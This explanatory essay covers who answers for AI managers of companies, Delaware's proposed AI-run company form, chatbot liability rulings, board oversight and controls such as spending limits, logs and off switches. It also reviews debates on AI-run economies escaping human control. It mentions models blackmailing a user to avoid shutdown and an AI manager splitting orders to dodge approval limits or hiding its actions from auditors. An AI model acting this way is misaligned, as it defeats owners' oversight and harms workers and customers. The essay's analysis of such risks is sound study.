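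An AIC has no board. The draft defines its manager as an AI agent, so an AIC must have an AI manager, whereas ordinary company law requires human directors. If the company loses its AI, the owner has to run it and appoint another within 30 days, and a court can dissolve the company if it goes longer without one. The AI alone could control day-to-day management, staffing, finances and strategy, which would make an AIC a fully autonomous corporation as long as its owner did not intervene.

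However, the draft does not allow a company without an owner. An AIC must have exactly one member, and it dissolves if it has none. Its operating agreement cannot change that rule, which closes the gap Bayern found in the Uniform Act. One AIC cannot own another, so nobody can use a chain of them to hide the absence of people. The owner sets the company's purpose, can inspect any record, can alter or replace the AI, and can close the business. In effect, the draft gives the AI the first three columns of the grid of delegation and reserves the fourth for the owner.

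Under the draft, the company owns property and makes contracts, not the AI agent, although some news reports have described the agent itself as having a kind of legal personhood. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) wrote in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, the article announcing the plan, that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but in the June draft only the owner can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. The draft does treat the AI somewhat like a person in presuming that it knows whatever it could derive from its training and intends the consequences a prudent person would foresee.

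The draft also reverses the duties a corporate lawyer would expect. The owner owes the company loyalty and care. The draft instructs the AI manager only to follow the operating agreement and the statute and to document its actions, though ordinary agency law might add further duties. The manager's duties are close to the duty of obedience that Fagan expects to become more important. They would suit a manager that carries out detailed rules better than one with a general instruction to make money.

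The trial would also be narrower than the publicity suggests. Only organisations registered in Delaware could apply, and an AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity and not an individual. Read literally, that would exclude a shop that sells to individuals, such as Andon Market.

Critics doubt that anyone needs the new form. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calling it "a solution in search of a problem". An AIC would add less managerial freedom than it appears to, because a single human director can already delegate nearly everything, but it would add legal certainty, a public label and a compulsory log. The draft's main author, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that protection from liability would be the owner's incentive to take part. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez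 respond that without the new form, autonomous businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

That answer resembles LoPucki's account of states competing for companies, and Delaware has a financial interest in competing. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. It also reports that Delaware's Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez, mentioned the revenue from a new type of company as a benefit. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so 20,000 of them would add 1% to that $2 billion.

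The federal government could end the competition between states. In October 2026 the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, James Comer, wrote to Delaware's governor to demand documents about the plan. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative who is sceptical of the plan, told Delaware Public Media (*Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026) that the real threat to Delaware's incorporation business would be a federal takeover of corporate law.

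## Who answers for an AI manager's decisions, and how people can keep control

An AI manager is not a legal person and owns nothing, so anyone it harms has to sue a company or a human. Suppose a Californian furniture retailer has one human director and an AI manager, which a consultancy set up using a large developer's model. In one month, the AI manager underpays a worker by $1,200 by leaving out his overtime. It wastes $75,000 by contracting to buy 5,000 lamps at $40 each when another supplier charges $25. It also tells a customer that she can return a $900 sofa within 90 days, although the company's limit is 30. The table shows who would probably be liable in each case.

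| | The company | Its director | The consultancy | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Underpaid worker** | Owes the wages, and often the same sum again | Possibly, if she was personally involved | Only to the company, under their contract | Unlikely |
| **Lamp contract** | Has to pay for the lamps | Only if she acted in bad faith | Only to the company, under their contract | Unlikely |
| **Misled customer** | Owes her what she lost | Only if she took part | Possibly, if it was careless | Possibly, but largely untested |

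### Three mistakes and who pays for them

An employer owes wages whether a person or an AI calculated them. Under federal law, an underpaid worker can usually recover the missing pay and an equal sum on top, unless the company had reasonable grounds to believe it was paying lawfully. A company that never checked its AI manager's payroll would struggle to show such grounds. California also lets workers recover wages from a director or officer who personally caused the violation, so a director who ignored a complaint about pay would face a greater risk of personal liability than one who never heard about it.

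The lamp contract is probably binding. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under the version on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* page, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. The company might escape the contract if the mistake was so obvious that the supplier should have noticed it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) leaves that question to emerging industry norms. An order for 500,000 lamps might qualify as an obvious mistake, but a price of $40 for a $25 lamp would not.

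Even if a director had told the AI manager never to spend more than $10,000, the company might still have to honor a larger purchase. The Syracuse Journal of Science and Technology Law's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* distinguishes actual authority, which is what a business allows its chatbot to do, from apparent authority, which is what the business leads customers to believe the chatbot can do. If courts apply the same distinction to AI managers, a private limit will not release the company from a contract with a supplier who had no reason to know about it.

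The clearest precedent involves a misled customer. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. A page linked in the same answer ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, wrote that the airline had argued it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that customers need not check one part of a website against another, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

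A more senior court reached a similar result in Germany in May 2026. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had falsely told website visitors that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could tell why it had given those answers, and that an outside firm had trained it on accurate texts. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments. In the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court treated the chatbot as a tool under the company's control, citing as evidence that the company had easily reprogrammed it after a complaint. The ruling can still be appealed. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American ruling as of June.

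A Chinese court took a different view of a chatbot's promise to pay a user named Liang 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. The answer was wrong, but City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that the court rejected his claim because AI cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent. The furniture company would have trouble using that argument because it deployed its AI manager to deal with customers, whereas nobody had deployed the chatbot to offer compensation.

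These cases don't settle whether a careful company is liable. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. If the furniture company had tested its AI manager thoroughly and it still gave a rare false answer, a customer who had to prove carelessness might lose. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) proposes that the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it treats human staff. The company would then pay for the false answer however carefully it had tested. This seems fairer to the customer, who had no say in the choice of manager, and it gives the company a reason to keep looking for errors beyond what reasonable care requires.

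### When the developer might pay

The worker and the customer have no contract with the AI developer, and the developer's terms usually limit what its business clients can recover. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company, the consultancy and the developer could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that one of the others was more at fault.

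Courts have held developers liable when they also ran the service. A Hamburg court did so after the chatbot Grok falsely claimed that a German association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes a similar ruling in Munich. But both systems published false statements directly to the public, and a developer whose model follows a client's instructions has a better defence.

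Two American cases come closer to AI managers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a company selling software to screen job applicants could be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers using it. In May 2025, she allowed older applicants to pursue the claim collectively, without deciding whether the software had discriminated. In the other case, PYMNTS reports that a court in March 2026 blocked a shopping agent that logged in to its users' Amazon accounts, because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the users had. If that ruling survives an appeal, an AI manager that orders stock through a website may need permission from the website's operator as well as from its own owner.

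The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help with unpaid wages, overpriced goods or a shop's refusal to accept a return.

### What a board owes when it relies on AI

A director owes the company a duty of care, which includes informing herself before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which includes acting in good faith. Delaware lets a company's charter waive damages for directors' careless decisions, and most large companies have such a waiver. Shareholders who seek damages from directors after a disaster therefore usually have to show bad faith.

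Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and the cases that followed it, a board can fail at oversight by setting up no system for reporting problems or by consciously ignoring the system it has (Pierluigi Matera, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream, and shareholders alleged that the maker's board had no way of hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. The *McDonald's* decision of 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers, within their own areas of responsibility.

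Matera thinks that under these cases, directors of a company with an AI manager need to know what it does for the company, make sure someone tests it regularly, and arrange for serious problems to reach them. The cases do not require directors to understand how the model works. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or experts. An AI manager is not an officer, employee or expert, but its figures might count as company records.

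Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never receive, which is a problem when an AI manager writes the board's reports. Matera argues that directors should respond to signs that the monitoring itself has failed. If five workers have complained to the state about their pay but the AI manager's report mentions no disputes, the directors have to ask why. A sudden fall in the number of reported problems may be as worrying as a rise.

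Courts rarely find bad faith. In August 2026, a Delaware judge dismissed claims that Boeing's board had ignored warnings before a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in 2024. The board had received detailed safety reports, which the judge treated as evidence that it was paying attention. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, quotes the judge's remark that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." The three represented Boeing, but their account of the standard fits the other cases.

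The claims that survive dismissal tend to involve an obvious omission. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports that a court allowed most of a case against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent, who allegedly had no adequate system for complying with drug regulation. The eXp World Holdings case is closest to the underpaid worker's. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a ruling that directors and officers may breach their duties by failing to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct at work. Ignoring repeated signs that an AI manager underpays staff could plausibly breach those duties too.

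By May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Under existing case law, if the furniture company were a Delaware corporation, its director would be safe from such a claim despite all three mistakes, as long as she had arranged payroll tests and read the results.

### Where liability runs out

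Oversight duties protect the company, so any damages go to the company, not to the worker or the customer. Shareholders usually bring the claim on its behalf. A director who owns all the shares will not sue herself, so the claim may matter only if the company goes bankrupt and a trustee takes it over. Replacing officers with AI also reduces the number of people who owe these duties. A human head of personnel, for example, would have had to respond to signs of underpayment.

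Fraud and criminal price-fixing depend on intent. American courts can attribute an employee's intent to the company, but an AI manager is not an employee. If it lied and no person knew, it is unclear whether a court could attribute intent to the company. A prosecutor would have an easier case if the owner had read that the model lied to suppliers in tests and chose it for that reason. Otherwise, the company might profit from a deception that would have been a crime if a human manager had committed it. Victims could still sue for carelessness or breach of contract.

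Nobody can imprison an AI manager, and a fine falls on the company's owners. Under the Hamm judgment, however, the court can detain Aesthetify's managing directors for up to six months, or fine the company up to €250,000, if it culpably repeats the false claims. The threat works because the company has human directors who can change the chatbot.

A company can also have too little money to pay. Its owner's expected loss from an accident is

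p × min(H, A)

where p is the probability of the accident, H is the harm and A is what the company owns. Suppose an AI manager has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm, and the company has $100,000. Society's expected loss is $50,000 a year, but the owner's is only $1,000. A $10,000 safety measure that halved the risk would save society $25,000 and the owner $500, so an owner who cared only about money would not buy it. Courts can sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, but usually only when they have abused the company form, and having little money is seldom enough by itself.

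### Working for an AI manager

Luna could not legally employ the San Francisco boutique's staff, so Andon Labs employs them. Stan reports that Andon Labs says it guarantees their pay and legal protection because nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgement alone. An underpaid worker could also claim against a technology company, not just against a shop that is running out of money. But Andon Labs chose to offer this protection, and another owner could employ the staff through a separate company that has almost no money.

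The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bans dismissal by algorithm. It is the strictest European rule on dismissal, but it covers only workers at businesses that organise work through apps and websites. According to the National Law Review, the people overseeing the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and platforms must evaluate its effects on workers at least every two years.

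Under the definition in Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a platform provides a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, at a customer's request. It must also organise paid work as an essential part of that service and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions. An AI-run cleaning agency that took bookings through an app would qualify. The Stockholm café probably does not, because its customers order at the counter.

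EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November. An estimated 43 million people in the EU do platform work.

The café's baristas have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions that include explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a computer-generated credit score can be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a dismissal recommended by an AI manager might still count as automated even if a human signs it. The EU's AI Act will add requirements for hiring and dismissal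 systems, but *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 or later.

American employers can generally dismiss staff for any lawful reason, and usually no rule requires a person to make the decision. General laws still apply, including the Civil Rights Act's ban on discrimination, as The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) points out. Some states and cities have added to these:

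- Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in hiring, discipline or dismissal, and bans uses that have a discriminatory effect.
- New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of software that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions. The rule does not cover dismissal.
- California's governor vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

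An AI manager could therefore follow all these rules and still fire a New Yorker without a person reviewing the case, as long as it did not discriminate.

### Approval and the people who give it

An owner who does not want to rely on lawsuits can limit what an AI manager is able to do. The most obvious limit is to require human approval above a set value. If the furniture company's payment and contract software had held every commitment over $10,000 until the director agreed, it would have held the lamp contract. Reviewing each contract properly might take her three hours, or 120 hours a year for 40 contracts, and some suppliers would not wait.

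The limit would not have caught the missing overtime or the answer about the sofa, because both involved small sums. An AI manager could also stay under the limit by buying the same lamps in 25 orders of $8,000, either to avoid the delay or because smaller orders suited the supplier. The software can prevent this by adding up orders to each supplier over a month, but someone has to think of every such gap in advance.

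Approval also depends on the reviewer being willing to disagree. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. For events the aid failed to point out, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. The students with the aid could see the same instruments but had apparently stopped checking them.

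Professional training reduces people's tendency to accept wrong suggestions from AI but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A furniture company's director reviewing an AI manager's lamp prices probably knows less about them than a radiologist knows about scans.

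People can also trust software too little, as when Amazon warehouse managers overrode the software's staffing plans. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that organisations using less reliable AI need strict human oversight and workers whose trust in the AI matches its reliability. To get independent judgement, a firm can have reviewers write down what they would pay for the lamps before they see the AI manager's price. Few firms would do this for every contract, probably because it takes longer.

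### A named officer, and a record of what happened

A company can make one person responsible for its AI manager. She would set its limits, receive complaints and answer to the board for failures. Under the *McDonald's* ruling, she would also owe the company a duty of oversight. The main cost is her salary, which would have to be high enough to attract someone competent who accepts the legal risk. This control could catch small mistakes such as the missing overtime, since the worker would know whom to call.

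Making an officer responsible for an AI manager's decisions fails when the officer has no realistic chance of intervening. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its human safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been inattentive, but the company had given her the tedious job of watching a machine that nearly always worked. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. To be able to intervene, an officer needs the power to stop the AI manager, enough staff to check its work, and a budget that it does not control.

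Logs help people find out what went wrong. A useful log records the AI manager's instructions, the information it had, and what it did, and the company stores it where the AI manager cannot change it. An outside auditor can compare a sample of the log with other evidence, such as suppliers' invoices and workers' timesheets. Storing logs is cheap, but auditing them takes time. If an AI manager lies in one message out of a hundred, an auditor has to check about 300 randomly chosen messages to have a 95% chance of finding a lie, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per message.

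Auditors find problems after the fact, and they can miss a lie if the log contains only the AI manager's own version of events. Companies also have a reason to keep poor records, because records can be used against them in court. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a Delaware case in which a chief executive's conversations with an AI chatbot helped prove that his company had deliberately broken a contract. A detailed log would be just as useful to anyone suing the furniture company. Companies will therefore tend to keep fewer records than outsiders need, unless the law requires a minimum.

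### Money limits and the off switch

Spending limits cost little to set up, and persuading an AI manager to ignore them has little effect if a bank enforces them. A card with a $5,000 limit declines a $6,000 payment whatever the AI manager believes, though it will occasionally block a good purchase. The AI manager could still email a supplier and commit the company to buying $200,000 of lamps, because the card limits only payments. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* notes that an agent's purchase may depend on the user's first instructions, standing settings, the seller's terms and the payment approval, which makes it hard to say when the contract was formed. A company can reduce the risk by telling suppliers in writing that orders above the limit need a director's signature. Neither measure helps the worker or the sofa buyer, because underpaying the worker and misleading the buyer cost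 the company nothing at the time.

Requiring companies to carry insurance or hold capital would help people whom a poor company could not otherwise compensate. In the earlier example, insuring against the full $5 million would cost at least $50,000 a year. If the insurer cut the premium by $25,000 for a company that bought the $10,000 safety measure, the owner would now gain by buying it. Holding $5 million in reserve would give similar protection, but would cost $200,000 a year if the money earned four percentage points less than it could elsewhere. Either requirement would close a business the size of the San Francisco boutique, which takes in about $4,000 a month.

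Insurers would also need to know how often AI managers cause harm, and they have few past claims to go on. Clients that share one model could all suffer the same failure at once, which is much harder to insure than unconnected accidents. Some policies would also leave gaps in coverage. Employers' liability policies in America, for instance, commonly exclude unpaid wages, so workers owed wages would still depend on the company's own funds.

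The last resort is to suspend the AI manager by cutting off its access to bank accounts, email and other systems. Aesthetify disabled its chatbot immediately after receiving a complaint, and its website could run without it. This would be much harder for a company whose AI manager runs the payroll and deals with all the suppliers. The company would have to keep its records up to date, employ enough people capable of taking over, and practise by running the business without AI for a day every few months. The main cost is employing people whose skills are rarely used, and a company under pressure would cut that first.

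Suspension also comes too late for harm that happens quickly or goes unnoticed. The company could program the system to stop automatically when refunds or pay disputes exceed a certain level, though this would cause some false alarms. The switch must also work without the AI manager's cooperation, since models in experiments have blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

For the furniture company, the cheapest useful combination is probably a bank-enforced spending limit, written notice to suppliers, and an outsider who checks a few payslips and customer conversations each month. These measures would have limited the damage from all three mistakes, but they would be much less effective against an AI manager that was trying to hide what it did.

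### What large companies disclose

Outsiders can see very little of this. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. The sample was the world's 100 largest companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. A language model classified passages from 539 documents, and people checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate was 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

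One of the 24 risks, "loss of human agency", includes people delegating key decisions to AI. Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged this risk, all in the information sector, and none of the 100 smaller companies did. The resulting estimate for the largest 1,000 companies is 0.4%, though the true figure could be as high as 3.1%. By comparison, 41% of the largest 100 acknowledged that AI might discriminate.

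These figures do not measure how much companies delegate, because a firm might let AI make thousands of decisions without calling this a risk, or mention the risk and delegate nothing. The category also covers people feeling disempowered by AI, which has little to do with management. Saeri and colleagues asked 173 companies to correct or add to the documents the researchers had found, and only 16 responded. The sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

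Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked a measure to a particular risk. An investor who reads that a company has "human oversight" cannot tell whether a person examines each dismissal or signs a list of them once a week. Mandatory reporting might help. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them publish the figures. An equivalent rule for AI managers would require companies to report which decisions AI makes alone, how often people reject its proposals, and how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

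## What an economy of AI-run companies could do to human control

A spending limit or an off switch controls one company but does little about what many AI-run companies might do together, even if each obeys its owner.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described how such an economy could escape human control in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He calls it the production web, and it develops in six steps:

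1. Software firms sell a management assistant that analyses a company's cash flow, messages and workflows. Managers find that it can supervise their staff directly.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
3. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they negotiate faster than human-run firms. With robotic factories, they eventually need nothing from companies outside the network.
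4. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records that would show what the companies are doing.
5. People receive plenty of very cheap goods. American competition law judges harm largely by what consumers pay, so nobody can make a case against the companies.
6. People realise too late that the companies are pursuing production for its own sake. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended facilities. Industry gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

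The fourth step no longer sounds far-fetched. In Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked what would happen once AI agents had a cryptocurrency for trading with each other and once they began paying people to do tasks. The last step is harder to believe, because companies normally need customers, and the final customers are people.

In his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagined how an economy might run without people buying anything, using robot companies with robot workers and robot owners. One company buys steel to make mining robots, and another buys mining robots to produce steel. Suppose a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore to make 10 tonnes before it wears out. Each robot then supplies the steel for five more, so a single robot leads to nearly 10 million after ten generations.

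The economist Robert Murphy replied in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) that robots cannot multiply without human approval if people own the raw materials. In the example, an owner of the ore who charged 8 of every 10 tonnes of steel would leave each robot just enough to replace itself, and growth would stop. Murphy blames any remaining danger on badly defined property rights. His answer works as long as courts enforce those rights and the owner uses them. An owner whose AI manager sells the ore automatically might not realize she could stop the process.

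### Why it may not matter which company acts

Critch credits Alexander as a forerunner and adds the claim that people lose control regardless of which firm or AI takes which step. The outcome is the same when he retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks automating themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies. It is also the same in a faster version, where DAOs take over much of the economy in about a year.

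Critch compares the production web to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the companies going, because a company that produces more slowly loses business to a faster one.

The version with automated banks is the most realistic about politics. Regulators demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. When people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

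If Critch is right, retraining or shutting down one AI system would achieve little, because another would take over its role. Governments would also have to reduce the competitive pressure or give companies better ways to cooperate. But Critch wrote all the endings himself, so their agreement illustrates his claim but doesn't test it. He also acknowledges research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

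### Whether loyal AI managers would let it happen

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods of training AI from human feedback, objected in the comments on the post that the story depends on AI managers failing their owners. He argued that a company that reliably did what its shareholders wanted might automate everything and invest heavily, but only to benefit them later. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI manager would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He also asked why such a manager would not explain the danger to the board.

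One possible reply is that competition leaves the manager no choice, because a company that spends money on people grows more slowly than one that reinvests everything. Christiano thinks this effect is far too weak. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their returns, and one person reinvests a smaller fraction, s. Once the economy has grown by a factor of G, she still has this fraction of her original share of the world's wealth:

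G^(s / 0.99 − 1)

The table shows the result when the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

| She reinvests | Her share of world wealth, compared with the start | Her wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times as much |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100 times as much |
| 50% | 1% | 100 times as much |
| Nothing | 0.01% | The same |

Christiano estimated that someone who reinvested 95% of her returns would lose about half her share. The formula gives a loss of about a third, which makes his case slightly stronger. But his case depends on people reinvesting nearly all their returns. Someone who spends half of hers becomes a hundred times richer but loses 99% of her economic influence. She might not mind until she had to bid against the companies for something in fixed supply, such as land.

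Critch replied that no AI manager in his story has to betray anyone. At first, the manager meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the manager to hold fewer. The manager warns that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes all the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

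He also warned against treating a nearly aligned system as a perfectly aligned one, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each decision lost 0.01% of the board's intent, about 10% would be gone after 1,000 decisions and 63% after 10,000. Regular meetings could correct the drift before it grew. But the losses compound this way only if each decision builds on the one before, and many small mistakes in a business are unrelated.

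Christiano considers a manager that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants a central example of misalignment, so part of the dispute with Critch is about what the word means. Christiano also thinks that preserving human values reduces efficiency very little once AI systems are well aligned, so researchers should concentrate on aligning them. Critch thinks that small advantages from ignoring those values can add up before anyone regulates them, and that researchers should work more on how companies and countries bargain.

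Critch and Christiano could both be right about the cost of human approval. It might cost a whole economy little and still take much of a supermarket chain's thin profit. The chain needs a rule that binds its rivals too, as Critch's argument implies, and society can easily afford it, as Christiano's implies.

Another participant, Carl Shulman, argued that governments would impose a slowdown, because a handful of them are powerful enough to force one and honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. His argument depends on the advisers being honest, and he accepted that it could fail if AI let tiny countries or firms match the great powers. Critch was less confident. He put the chance that a race between cultures to give up control of their technology would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3%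 for a takeover by a single power. Both figures were personal guesses made in 2021.

Critch's account is weakest on how companies would come to work together against their owners. Christiano asked why, for instance, an American manufacturer's AI would share its know-how with a Chinese competitor, when firms that did so would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but that would be an ordinary deal that benefits both sets of owners.

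### From companies to governments and culture

"Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond companies. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. This dependence gives people some influence over all three, and they could lose that influence as AI takes over their roles. The losses would reinforce one another. Rich AI-run companies could lobby governments, for example, while governments funded by taxes on AI would have less reason to protect human workers.

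Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human control could become permanent, and even lead to human extinction, even if each AI system does what its designers intended. One of them, David Duvenaud, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he put the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He points out that even if nobody earns a wage, the profits still go to the people who own the companies. Most people could lose their influence, but he sees no reason why the leaders of the main countries and AI firms would lose theirs. There are only a few dozen of them, and aligned AI would give them honest advice and help them reach agreements. He guesses that everyone losing control even though alignment is solved is about ten times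 less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British tax collectors still work in the King's name, but he has little say in what they collect or how the government spends it. A reader pointed out that British kings lost their power openly, with Parliament's supporters beheading Charles I and later overthrowing James II. People would notice if AI systems displaced human leaders in the same way.

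Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this criticism. He argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance, conflict and changes of mind. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. The bills in Ohio and Missouri to ban AI managers are a small example of organised resistance.

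Resistance needs leverage, though. Parliament could refuse the king money and raise an army, and workers can strike, but a strike puts no pressure on a company that does not need workers. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics answer concerns about one system by pointing to another. They say that states can regulate the economy, culture can influence states, and economic power can shape culture. Each claim is reasonable, but all three systems would rely less on people at the same time. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed early, while companies and governments still need human cooperation.

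People's ability to take decisions back from AI matters more than how many they have delegated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent loss of any realistic way to restore it. By that definition, a country could depend on AI-run companies for nearly everything without being permanently disempowered, as long as it could replace them.

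Other recent papers suggest that people might not notice when the loss of control becomes hard to reverse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while producing work that reflects human values less well, the damage could begin while every company still has human managers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that governments will keep responding to visible emergencies and neglect the slow loss of people's economic role, while elected representatives approve whatever AI systems recommend. Both papers describe possible mechanisms, and nobody has yet measured such an effect across an economy.

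Some proposals try to keep people in charge through the design of the AI. A participant in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* wants AI to extend what its user can do, as a prosthetic leg does, rather than carry the user around as bearers would. But companies and governments deploy much of the AI in use, so such AI might extend their power more than any individual's. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* objects that AI designed to complement people would at best delay full automation.

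### A milder future

*A brief history of the automated corporation*, a fictional history written in 2024 and set in 2041, begins much like Critch's story but turns out better. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Over the following years, AI takes over management layers, and many slow adopters go bankrupt because they cannot match their rivals' prices. By 2041, AI effectively runs most new companies. Every country except two small ones still requires human directors, but many of those directors leave much or all of the work to AI.

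The biggest companies have the most data about good management, so they start to absorb whole industries. Regulators then break up the monopolies, and do so more readily than in the past because splitting an automated firm usually wastes less. AI-run companies also cause less legally actionable harm than the human-run firms they replaced.

Some AI-run companies still break the law. After scandals in 2036, America and the EU make providers of management software liable for helping clients do so, and the main providers stop allowing illegal uses. Small providers fill the gap with less capable software that will help clients break the law. When the authorities catch a client, the provider goes bankrupt, but its owners have already made enough money to justify the risk. Companies with too little money to pay for the harm they cause are still a legal problem, but they are now the software providers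 rather than the AI-run companies.

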